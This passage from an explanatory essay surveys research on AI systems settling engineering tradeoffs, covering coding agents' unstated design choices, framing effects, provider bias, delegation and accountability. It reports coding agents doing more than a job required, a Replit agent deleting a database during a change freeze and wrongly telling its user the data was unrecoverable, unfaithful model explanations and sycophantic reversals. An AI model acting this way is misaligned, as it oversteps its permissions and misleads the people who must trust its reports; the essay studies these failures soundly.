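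Capilla and colleagues conclude that Copilot's results were mostly better and more accurate, but listing more risks and tradeoffs doesn't necessarily make a review better. They didn't grade how severe the extra risks were, and they say the accuracy of the extra tradeoffs needs further study. Some of those tradeoffs involved cost or usability, which the students had been told to ignore. The study also compared Copilot with undergraduates, whose reviews a working architect might easily improve on.

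In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, an October 2026 workshop paper, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan compared AI agents with published reviews. They collected 18 cases that used ATAM and 21 that used SAAM, an older method for assessing how easily a system can be changed. For each case, they gave the agents only what the human reviewers knew at the start and withheld the reviewers' conclusions.

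Four agents shared the work. A "Customer" answered questions about the system, a "Manager" turned business goals into scenarios, an "Architect" checked the scenarios against the design, and an "Evaluation Team" listed the risks and tradeoffs. If the Manager proposed a scenario that the design couldn't support, such as no downtime during a major update, the Architect could send it back. All four agents used the same language model. The researchers tried Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all of which now have successors.

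Two of the three authors then rated the reports from 1 to 5 on relevance (whether the findings concerned the system under review), coherence (whether the reasoning held together), completeness (whether the report included the critical points human experts had raised), and conciseness (whether it avoided padding).

| Method and model | Relevance | Coherence | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
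| ATAM, Gemini | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| ATAM, DeepSeek | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| ATAM, Claude | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| SAAM, Gemini | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| SAAM, DeepSeek | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| SAAM, Claude | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The paper's abstract reports scores of 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, but no single system achieved both. Gemini scored the 4.5 on ATAM, and Claude scored the 3.9 on SAAM. Completeness was the lowest score for Gemini and DeepSeek under both methods, which is a drawback in a tool meant to find risks.

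Claude's ATAM reviews cost the most, at about $0.40 each, and took just under five minutes, while its SAAM reviews took six and a half. Kakran and colleagues estimate that a human ATAM review takes three to four person-weeks and costs between $5,000 and $10,000. The agents do save time and money, but less than the difference between these figures, because they started from tidy summaries of published papers. Somebody had already interviewed people and reconciled their documents. The model that prepared the summaries also missed relevant scenarios in 7 of the 39 cases and invented small details in 2, which the authors corrected by hand. An architect would also have to read the agents' report and remove whatever didn't matter.

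The agents listed many trivial risks alongside critical ones and often ranked minor ones, such as mismatched software dependencies, above structural problems. Ranking risks requires knowing what the business can tolerate, and the agents had only a summary to work from. They did better on the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) when the summary included scenarios that people had already suggested.

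In one case, an agent improved on the published review. For Wargame 2000, a missile-defence simulation, Claude pointed out the time needed to run realistic missile simulations. Kakran and colleagues consider this a critical concern, but the human review hadn't mentioned it. The original team may have missed it or left it out of scope. Either way, finding it for $0.40 is a strong reason to run such a tool before the experts meet. The ratings are much weaker support for using the tool in place of the experts, because two authors were rating their own system.

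Replacing the human raters with another model would make the test cheaper but less reliable. Kakran and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score the same reports. It gave Claude the highest mark for relevance on ATAM, where the human raters preferred Gemini's own reports. It also scored Claude's conciseness at 4.1, while the human raters scored it at 3.2. The researchers suspect that Gemini 3 Flash is biased towards long answers.

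### Designing the robot or writing the equations

A September 2026 robot-design study shows that much depends on which part of the work the AI does. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp asked GPT-5.5 to choose parts for a small four-rotor drone and for a wheeled robot that follows a line. The catalogues allowed about 77 billion combinations for the drone and 22 trillion for the wheeled robot. Buyers of either would want it to be cheap, fast and able to carry a heavy load, but those goals conflict.

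First the researchers had GPT-5.5 choose the parts directly. They ran it five times for each goal and robot, producing 30 designs across the three goals, and checked every design against a detailed engineering model that they had finished separately. They couldn't confirm that any of the designs was feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts for which the catalogue lacked a necessary figure, such as the power a motor can sustain. The designs did respond to the goal GPT-5.5 was given, so they might have looked good to a buyer who checked only the price or the speed.

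In the second approach, GPT-5.5 wrote the engineering model and left the choice of parts to a solver, a program that searches systematically for the best combinations:

1. GPT-5.5 received the requirements and a list of the properties in the catalogue, and wrote equations, constraints and objectives.
2. An engineer inspected them, corrected mistakes and added facts that GPT-5.5 could not have known, such as measured friction.
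3. The solver searched the catalogue and returned the Pareto set.

The solver guarantees that these designs are feasible and undominated in the model, but the physical robot may behave differently. In the drone's model, for example, flight time is 80% of the battery's energy divided by the power needed to hover and run the electronics, and it must be at least 10 minutes. A drone that would fly for 11 minutes on the full battery has a modeled flight time of 8.8 minutes, so the solver rejects it. If 95% of the energy is actually usable, the drone meets the requirement and the solver was wrong to reject it.

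Such assumptions made a large difference. An expert had independently written a model of the wheeled robot, and the researchers checked each model's best designs against the other model, though neither is the true one. Only 29 of the expert's 69 designs (42%) fully passed GPT-5.5's corrected model, and only 7 of the 34 designs from that model (21%) passed the expert's. Battery life caused the most disagreement, because the expert had counted all the listed energy as usable. Revisions to the AI-assisted model also changed which designs were best. Of 43 designs that were optimal under an early version, 19 broke a constraint in the final version, and the final Pareto set dominated the other 24.

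The score of zero out of 30 is less damning than it looks, because GPT-5.5 had to satisfy constraints it had never seen, and more than half of an expert's designs failed or could not be fully checked under the same kind of test. GPT-5.5 also had no solver, though many AI agents could now run one. The result still supports dividing the work this way, because the 80% figure is in an equation where an engineer can question it. When a model produces a parts list directly, an equally doubtful assumption may have shaped the list without appearing on it. The solver also returns the whole Pareto set, so the buyer still decides how much to pay for speed.

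Some researchers also have language models produce the weights. They usually use the analytic hierarchy process, Saaty's scoring method, in which someone compares the criteria two at a time. The answers should be consistent. If safety matters three times as much as cost, and cost twice as much as build time, then safety should matter six times as much as build time. A "consistency ratio" measures how inconsistent the answers are, and the usual limit is 0.1. In this example, rating safety four times as important as build time gives a ratio of about 0.02, which passes, while rating the two equally important gives about 0.3, which fails.

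*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes many studies for leaving out this consistency check. The check matters because *Doc2AHP* (2026) reports that the averaged comparisons of several AI agents frequently fail it. *Doc2AHP* addresses this by having a "leader" agent give instructions, such as making safety significantly more important than cost, and then finding consistent weights that follow them. The town would still have to ask whether it agrees with the leader agent, because consistent weights may not reflect the priorities of anyone who lives there.

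### The same tradeoff in different words

The council can test whether an AI is consistent without knowing the right answer. If the council rewords a question without changing its meaning, the AI's recommendation should stay the same.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) includes a case close to the town's. A storm threatens 600 pieces of municipal equipment. One plan loses 400 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of losing none and otherwise loses them all. Both plans save 200 on average, so a cautious town and a bold one can reasonably choose differently. But a town's choice shouldn't depend on whether the certain plan is described as losing 400 or saving 200.

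None of the six models met that standard. Across four scenarios, they chose the certain option between 27 and 79 percentage points less often when the question was worded in terms of losses rather than savings. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 84% of the time with the savings wording and 5% with the loss wording. The researchers then let the models read up to four short cards about the options' costs, timing and side effects. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. The cards may have reduced sensitivity to wording less than the smaller gaps suggest, because most of the added facts counted against the gamble. A model could have moved to the certain option for that reason and still have been sensitive to wording.

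All six models were fairly old by then, and the researchers had them answer without a separate reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that this kind of wording affected conversational models but not models that reason before answering. Another experiment suggests that this finding doesn't hold for advice in general.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. It described the same odds in different ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding, and asked the models to answer yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the answer in 32% of cases. The rate was 33% for GPT-5, a reasoning model, and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. The most common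 change was from "uncertain" when the odds were described in terms of success to "no" when they were described in terms of failure.

That is milder than a reversal but could still matter to a council, since a proposal marked "no" may never reach the meeting. The scenarios weren't about engineering, but engineers can also state failure rates either way. Converting the probabilities to a standard form is an easy partial remedy. When Zhang and colleagues did this before asking, the share of changed answers in a smaller test fell from 34% to 7%. A council could do the same and also put the question both ways.

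Wording can matter even more when one person's interest conflicts with a group's. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem worded in two ways that it treats as logically equivalent. The models chose one option 4% of the time with the first wording and 69% with the second.

A user who argues back poses a harder problem, because sometimes the recommendation should change. If a resident points out that the low street has a hospital on it, L goes up and C may become the right choice. If she says only that she is disappointed with B, she has given no reason to change the recommendation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that the AI assistants of the time often abandoned correct answers to factual questions when a user expressed doubt. Those assistants are long out of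 date, but the risk is still worth testing for in contested decisions, where a model that gives in can present its new answer as a reasonable change of weights. A fair test would include both kinds of objection and count ignoring the hospital as a failure.

### How consistent are human experts?

Wording also affects the people who would otherwise make these decisions. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, 84% of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for lung cancer when they read survival rates, but only 50% did when they read the equivalent death rates. That gap of 34 percentage points is larger than the smallest gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment but much smaller than the largest. Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their scenarios to 198 students. Those who had read no more than one card chose the certain option 19 percentage points more often under the "saved"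 wording. The students' result isn't directly comparable with the models' because the students always saw the "saved" questions first, and on different topics.

Engineers' estimates for the same task also vary when the wording stays the same. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced software professionals estimate 60 tasks over three months, with six of the tasks appearing twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, which is roughly the difference between 10 days and 17. A tradeoff between cost and quality that relies on such an estimate could easily change if the engineer made the estimate on another day.

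Language models vary from run to run as well. Guo and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every design task. OpenAI's o1 was the most consistent, passing all three attempts on 62% of the tasks it passed at least once. The figure for the least consistent model was 20%. It is hard to tell from these figures whether models or professionals are more consistent, since nobody gave both the same tasks under the same conditions.

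Models are much easier than engineers to check for consistency. An engineer would soon notice a repeated question, but a council can put the same question to a model fifty times in an afternoon, with the wording reversed and the options shuffled, without earlier answers affecting later ones.

An AI model can give consistent answers that are wrong. *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026) compared software designs from Claude, GPT and Gemini over repeated runs and reworded prompts. Gemini's designs varied with both. Claude's changed with the wording but stayed very similar when the prompt was the same, and several of its diagrams left out the same critical relationships each time. Three runs of the same model are more likely to repeat a mistake than three engineers who trained in different places, who may well make different mistakes and can catch each other's. A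 council should therefore give agreement between the runs less weight.

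## What AI systems choose when the goals are left unstated

A potter asks an AI agent for "a website that sells our pots and takes card payments". She doesn't say what should happen when two customers try to buy the last vase in the same second. The site can hold the vase for one customer while it checks the stock, which slows every checkout slightly, or it can accept both orders, which means she will have to apologise to one of the customers. Either is reasonable, but the agent has to choose one. When she tests the finished site by buying a vase, the payment goes through, and she never learns that the agent made this choice.

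*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research for users, sorts their responses to incomplete requests into three kinds: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and carries on, or answers as if nothing were missing. The potter's agent did the last. If it had stated its assumption in the middle of a long message about the finished site, the potter might well have missed it.

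Agents that maintain code and servers often guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of code, each worded in 32 ways from fully explicit to vague. The researchers had switched off the step where an agent asks for confirmation. Across five pairings of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Agents were almost as likely to act when the wording placed the job on a shared or live system. These were clear errors, because each job had one safe answer. The potter's case is harder to detect, because both designs work and a test purchase wouldn't show any difference between them.

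Some benchmarks ignore such choices too. *VISTA* (2026), which tests whether agents can build web apps, has them pick their own framework (the ready-made code an app is built on) and grades only whether the app works and looks right.

### Five ways a coding tool picks the design

Software architecture is the division of a program into parts and the way those parts connect. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six coding tools and identified five ways in which they settle it:

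1. Model selection. Different language models write differently structured code, so a developer who switches models in a menu also changes the design.
2. Task decomposition. An agent that hands each file to a separate sub-agent has drawn the boundaries between the program's parts.
3. Default configuration. Developers can write rules for an agent to follow. Without them, it falls back on whatever was common in its training data.
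4. Scaffolding and autonomous generation. A template comes with a framework, a database, a login system and a hosting method that its author chose long ago. An autonomous agent can choose all of these in response to one request.
5. Integration protocols. The tool determines how the program connects to outside services, either through a shared standard or through code that ties it to one platform.

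Human programmers also make choices that their clients never see. Konrad and colleagues think agents differ in that they make the choices in one bundle, take seconds over what a team might discuss for days, and don't record their reasons. A careful team would write a decision record, a short document stating what it decided, which alternatives it rejected, why, and who decided.

To illustrate the effect of wording, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a customer-service chatbot from three different requests:

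| Request | What the program contained | Files | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of FAQs | A loader for the FAQs and a chat handler | 2 | 141 |
| Reply in a fixed data format and check it | A format checker, retries and a fallback reply | 4 | 472 |
| Use three tools: search, account lookup and handover to a person | A list of tools, a loop to run them and a database | 6 | 827 |

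Konrad and colleagues describe these as three wordings of the same task. The tasks differ more than that suggests, because a chatbot that looks up accounts does more than one that reads out FAQs, and much of the extra code did what the request asked. They offer the example as an illustration, not proof. It does show the AI adding a database without being asked, since the third request, as the paper summarises it, names three tools but no database.

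Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, ran a better-controlled test by keeping the task fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 added the same sixty business rules, one at a time, to a sample pet clinic program. It did this ten times for each combination of two frameworks (Spring and OfficeFloor) and five conditions, producing 6,000 implementations. One condition gave the model only the request, one added a paragraph asking for well-structured code, one ran an automatic quality check, and one disclosed the formula used to score the code's structure. In the fifth, a second AI agent reviewed each change.

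The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7% to 20%, depending on the measure, but its location varied much more. On eleven measures of how the complexity was arranged, the first four conditions changed the Spring version 2.7 to 10 times as much as the OfficeFloor version. Instructions can therefore change a program's structure even when its job stays the same, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the framework. Sagenschneider works at OfficeFloor, so an independent repeat would be welcome, though the paper reports results unfavorable to OfficeFloor. Code concentrated in fewer places did better on comprehension, cost and time.

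### Where the defaults come from

An agent's habits matter most when nobody has stated the goals. Some habits lead it to choose one option when another would serve the request better. With others, it only keeps picking the same one of several good options.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, all since superseded. In one experiment, they gave the models 525 small Python tasks and told them to use an external library (a package of code written by other people) without saying which. Across all the tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. This habit of adding a library makes a program a little heavier, but the reference solution is only one of many that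 would work.

The same study has the clearest evidence of a poor choice. The researchers asked models to write the initial code for five projects where speed or control of memory matters, including a low-latency trading platform, and collected 100 answers per model for each. The models used Python most often, in 58% of cases, although it runs slowly compared with languages such as C++ and Rust. No model ever used Rust. A team might still want a quick prototype in Python, and the researchers did not compare how fast the programs ran. But these requests did state a goal, and Python was poorly suited to it. The models' own rankings of the best languages for each project also poorly predicted which ones they then used, so the choice is hard to defend as a considered judgement.

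Agents seem to choose more sensibly in real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined changes that agents had proposed to existing software. The libraries the agents used matched the norms of each language, such as web interface tools in TypeScript and cloud infrastructure tools in Go, and most of the new ones were for testing and development. But following the norm has drawbacks too. Konrad and colleagues point out that three popular app builders, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, all default to the same three technologies. Developers can move between such projects easily, but a security flaw in one of those technologies would affect many projects.

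#### Favouring the provider's own products

Google, Amazon and others sell both AI models and the cloud services that programs run on, so they would profit if their models favored those services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark that tests whether models steer programs towards their own provider's services. It contains 20 scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, in which several providers offer comparable services. Ten of the 13 models tested had ties to one of those providers. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as a control group. No Anthropic model was included.

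The control group is needed because every model might choose Amazon for storage just for its popularity. Bias here means how much more often a model picks a company's services than the control models do. If the control models picked Google's services 40% of the time and a Google model picked them 50% of the time, its bias would be 10 percentage points.

Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias when they wrote single pieces of code. The largest was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias was usually larger when models worked as agents and built whole ten-file projects:

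| Model | Single pieces of code | Whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

An early choice of provider also tended to carry over to later files. In each project, four later files had no technical need to use the same provider as the first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began with a Google service, 90.3% of the services in those four files were also Google's. Showing the agents a list of alternatives didn't reliably reduce bias. It cut Nova Pro's from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

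These results don't show that the programs were worse, since the services were comparable and an owner may like having one account and one bill. Catal and colleagues also warn against reading the results as evidence of intent, because the bias could come from training data. The bias still matters in a contested decision because owners differ in how much they mind depending on one supplier, and these agents created that dependence without anyone having considered it.

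#### Existing code against new instructions

Agents usually extend existing programs, where the old code strongly influences their choices. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials with four agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. They studied six small choices, such as whether a program should send a task's number as a numeral or as text. Both versions passed the same tests.

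With no relevant code to copy, the agents all favored the same options, choosing them in 359 of 360 trials. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code, again in 359 of 360 trials. The task in those trials told them to follow existing conventions, so the result partly reflects obedience to that instruction. But in four real open-source projects, where the agents had no guidance about the choice, all 945 working and classifiable solutions to an error-handling task also followed the nearby code.

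The style the agents adopted depended heavily on where examples appeared in the code. When three example files belonged to the feature being extended, 96% of runs adopted their style, compared with 4% when the files belonged to a similar feature elsewhere in the program. With one model, moving two examples between files raised adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15. Consistency with existing code is a virtue, so these results show habit rather than poor choice. But because an agent's choice can depend on which file an old example is in, it would be a mistake to treat that choice as evidence of what the owner wants.

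Stated intent had a much stronger effect. In a program whose existing code all used a different style, agents followed the new style in 59 of 60 trials when a written rule gave it priority. They did so in 38 trials when given an example without the rule, and in none when given no guidance. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the agent's standing instructions raised success from 0 to 117 out of 120. Owners can therefore redirect an agent with a sentence, at least when the choice is simple and they know there is one to make.

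### Asking the programmer first

The potter couldn't have written that sentence, because she didn't know about the choice. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, describe a tool that brings such choices to the programmer before an agent writes the code. It works in five steps, which the researchers illustrate with software for running an academic conference:

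1. The programmer types a goal, such as controlling who can see the details of a submitted paper.
2. Aporia asks yes/no questions, five at a time. One is whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Each comes with arguments and links to the relevant code.
3. Each answer goes into a "Decision Bank", a list that the programmer can edit. She can also add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about.
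4. Aporia writes a group of tests for each decision.
5. An agent writes the program and runs the tests.

In the researchers' example, the question about reviewers reminds the organiser that he wants to hide authors' names as well. An ordinary planning agent might have answered the question itself somewhere in a long plan, and he would probably have accepted the plan without reading it.

Fourteen people, eight students and six professional engineers, each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used the same language model. Participants then described from memory how their programs behaved, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. Participants were wrong about 4.7% of the behaviours they described with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let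 them open the paper itself.

This is fair evidence that the questions helped people understand what they had built. The study can't show that they made better decisions, because nobody graded the decisions and the participants weren't actually running a conference. They made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but the tool repeatedly asked them questions, and each click on "yes" counted as a decision. The measure closest to the potter's problem is the number of behaviours that a program had and its maker never mentioned. That averaged 1.7 with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also chose tasks with many open choices, and they don't claim that the method suits routine repairs.

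More questions can also mean more careless answers. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them, and eleven of the fourteen said they didn't always engage with the tests. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Some questions are also irrelevant to the person who gets them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) tested a tool that shows users the decisions behind an agent's work. One participant noticed decisions they had made without thinking, but a designer who didn't write code considered the choices about an algorithm irrelevant to her.

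Aporia's yes/no questions suit decisions that a test can check, such as whether authors can see reviews. They don't capture well how much of one thing someone would give up for another, such as how much slower a checkout the potter would accept to avoid one apology a month.

### The argument from authority

A programmer who answers Aporia's questions may not have the authority to decide them. The people who run the conference should decide whether reviewers stay anonymous, but a programmer who clicks "yes" can settle it for them as quietly as an agent would. Authority is the right to decide, and it doesn't depend on ability. An AI system might weigh cost against flood risk better than anyone on the town council, but the right to commit the town's money still belongs to the council.

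This distinction supports an argument against letting AI systems settle contested tradeoffs at all, however well they perform when the goals are given:

1. Settling a contested tradeoff requires stated priorities.
2. Those priorities belong to the people entitled to set them.
3. An AI system is not one of those people.

Therefore an AI system may recommend an option but may not settle the choice.

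#### Can an AI system infer the priorities?

The first premise is too strong. The priorities have to be known, but they can sometimes be inferred from past decisions. Suppose the council has replaced three pumping stations in twenty years and each time turned down extra safety that cost more than about £300,000 per tenth of a percentage point. An AI system could infer from the minutes that the council would prefer B, even though nobody had stated a weight.

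Records are an uncertain guide, however. A past purchase usually fixes a weight only within a wide range, and the council may have been short of money that year. What people write down can also conflict with what they do. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that only 2.2% of the statements about where things are located were real errors. But of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the existing code already broke 33 (18%) when developers wrote them, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken.

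An agent would infer from the code that the team didn't care about those rules, and from the file that it did. Ghimire and Damian suggest that the rules often describe an architecture the team wants but doesn't yet have. If so, an agent that copies the old code misreads the team's priorities. Knowing the reasons for the rules would help an agent decide whether to follow them or the code, but in a survey of popular projects that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the directives to agents gave no reason.

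Even a perfect inference would not refute the other two premises. A woman may know exactly which house her brother would buy, but she can't sign the contract for him. Inference is most useful for drafting a recommendation that the person entitled to decide can quickly correct.

#### Whose priorities are they?

The second premise is easy to apply to the potter because she owns the shop. In the town, the council can claim the right to set the weights because it was elected, but the residents of the low street can also claim it because they bear the risk. An AI system that picks one side's weights takes a position in any dispute over who is entitled to set them.

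Experts know more than a town council about how often a pump fails, but they can't determine from that how much of the library budget the town should give up for a safer pump. Their expertise is therefore not enough reason to let them set the priorities. A council that weighs the two differently from its engineers hasn't made an engineering error, though it may still choose badly. The right to decide includes the right to make some poor decisions, within limits such as a building code that the council can't waive.

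A better objection is that most design choices don't matter to anybody. No owner has a view on whether a task's number is sent as a numeral or as text, and asking would waste her time. This doesn't undermine the premise, which only needs to cover contested decisions, but somebody has to identify which ones those are. If the potter's accounting software reads only numerals, the choice matters to her, and the agent may not know the software exists.

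#### Can people authorise an AI system in advance?

No AI system owns the potter's shop or holds a seat on the council, so the third premise is true as stated. But people can delegate their authority. The council could resolve to keep paying for safety as long as each tenth of a point costs no more than £300,000, and to spend no more than £6 million. An AI system that then ordered B would be carrying out the council's decision.

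Machines already act on advance permissions of this kind, such as the limit a bank sets on Brewer's cash machine. The argument's conclusion therefore needs to change. An AI system has no authority of its own to settle a contested tradeoff, but it may do so if someone entitled to make that decision has delegated it.

Advance permission covers only the situations that the people who wrote it thought of. If B would stand in a wetland and the resolution doesn't mention wetlands, the AI system can follow the rule exactly and still make a choice that the council never considered. It should then go back to recommending instead of deciding. The permission also works only if the AI system keeps to it. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' trials followed written rules almost every time, but those rules specified the exact result. A rule such as "Choose the best-value provider" would leave plenty of room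 for the habits that Catal and colleagues measured.

#### Don't clients already delegate to engineers?

A client who commissions a house extension rarely specifies the depth of a beam. The engineer weighs cost against stiffness without telling the client. If a human engineer may make that tradeoff when the client hasn't stated a preference, it is fair to ask why an AI agent shouldn't.

When people delegate work, much of what looks like the worker's discretion is the result of early questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The clients' first requests left out critical requirements. In conversations where more requirements emerged later, an average of 69.2% of them did so in the first quarter of the exchange.

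AI agents can also ask questions. Li and colleagues had nine models question a simulated client and then build the software without further help. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every acceptance test in 67 of the 100 jobs. The simulated client answered from a complete list of requirements, so the experiment tested only whether agents can discover priorities that already exist. The potter has never thought about two people buying the same vase, so an agent that asked her would have to explain the choice well enough for her to form a view.

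The comparison with engineers still holds in part. Clients let engineers make tradeoffs without saying how much each factor matters, and they could do the same with an AI system. But clients and engineers share an understanding of what the engineer may decide. A client expects the engineer to pick the beams, to ask before doing anything that changes the budget or the use of a room, and to disclose a financial interest in the steel supplier. Someone who asks an agent for a website has much less idea of what she is handing over, and may not know that the agent's maker also sells hosting. Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she has agreed to the agent's choice of hosting. Showing her a short list of the decisions that affect her costs, her customers or her dependence on a supplier would make her agreement more meaningful.

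A client can also delegate only decisions that are hers to make. The company that operates the pumping station may let an agent choose whether to service the pumps in spring or autumn, but it can't let the agent decide how much flood risk is acceptable on the low street, because the council never gave the company that decision.

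## What accountability is and whether an AI system can have it

Suppose the town builds B, and the company that operates it lets an AI agent schedule the maintenance. In March the agent moves the backup generator's service from spring to autumn, when contractors charge less. In September, during a storm, a lorry skids on a wet road and brings down the station's power line. The generator fails to start, the pumps stop and the low street floods. A resident who asks who was responsible could mean several things, and in this invented case each has a different answer:

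| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who caused the flood? | The lorry driver, among others, though he was driving carefully |
| Who had a duty to prevent it? | The operating company, whose contract requires a working generator |
| Who deserves blame? | The maintenance manager, who saw a warning about the generator in August and ignored it |
| Who owes compensation? | The council, which promised to cover flood losses when it chose B over C |
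| Who must account for it? | The company's chief executive, whom the council's flood committee can question and whose contract it can end |

The agent's decision also helped cause the flood, since a spring service would have found the fault. People often misunderstand each other after an accident because "responsibility" can mean causing an outcome, having a duty or deserving blame. Liability means owing compensation. The chief executive may have done nothing wrong and may pay none of the damages, but her position obliges her to account for the flood.

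### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the pumping station, the chief executive is the actor and the flood committee is the forum.

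Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because they distinguish answering to somebody from merely volunteering information. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to use them, and another body may impose them. An ombudsman who can only expose waste is still a forum if parliament can act on what he finds.

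This definition is narrower than everyday usage. The company could publish every maintenance log, but that would be transparency, and nobody might read them. It could ask residents in March how much risk they would accept, but that would be consultation, which comes before a decision, whereas an actor gives an account afterwards. The council could cap the maintenance budget, which would control the company without making it explain anything. (Philosophers often use the word differently. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, for example, uses "accountability" for whether someone is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment, which is closer to blame.)

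Most public bodies answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Each applies its own standards, and he calls this the problem of many eyes. In a contested decision, the forums may also weigh the same considerations differently. An auditor might praise the company for saving money on the generator, while the residents of the low street condemn it for the same choice.

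### Putting the agent before the committee

Suppose the committee summons the agent instead of the chief executive. Councillors could type in questions, get immediate replies, and judge whether autumn was a sensible choice. But the agent would answer only because the company had left it running and given the committee access. The company could end the hearing by closing an account, so the obligation to explain would still belong to the company.

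The agent's explanations would need checking. It might give a reasonable justification, such as having weighed a cheaper service against a small extra risk, even if something else had driven the choice. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Those models are long out of date, but Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem in 2025 with models that reason at length before answering.

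People also give mistaken accounts of why they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right most often. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. A chief executive who testifies can be just as mistaken about her own motives, which is one reason committees also ask for documents.

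An AI agent might do better with documents. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues in a text hosted by the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto that digital technology should make it easier to keep accounts of actions and consequences. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recommends recording an agent's actions and the data it uses while it works, because an agent can invent an explanation afterwards. The paper cites a 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database during a freeze on changes. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data, but he then did so himself. This mistake doesn't show that the agent misreported its reasons, but it would have misled anyone who relied on the agent's testimony.

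The committee could see from a log that the agent had read the contractors' prices and never opened the generator's fault history. The log probably wouldn't show how much extra flood risk the agent would accept to save £1,000. Councillors could read and dispute that rate if the company had written it down as a rule, but if it was implicit in the model, they could only infer it from many decisions.

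The remaining part of accountability is facing consequences. Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* argues that people already treat computers in ways that would be monstrous if done to a worker, such as scrapping one for being half a second slower than its replacement. If the aim is better maintenance next year, correcting the agent may well work better than reprimanding a manager, because one change can apply to every copy of the agent.

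Correction is still different from a sanction. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* cites the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's point that punishing something that can't contest the charge turns punishment into mere discipline. There is also a practical difference because, as Bovens notes, many actors anticipate a forum's verdict and change course beforehand. A chief executive who might lose the contract has a reason to check the generator in March. Whether the prospect of replacement would make an agent more careful is an open empirical question, and an agent that acted to avoid replacement would create other problems. The committee also can't retrain the agent itself and can only press the company to do so.

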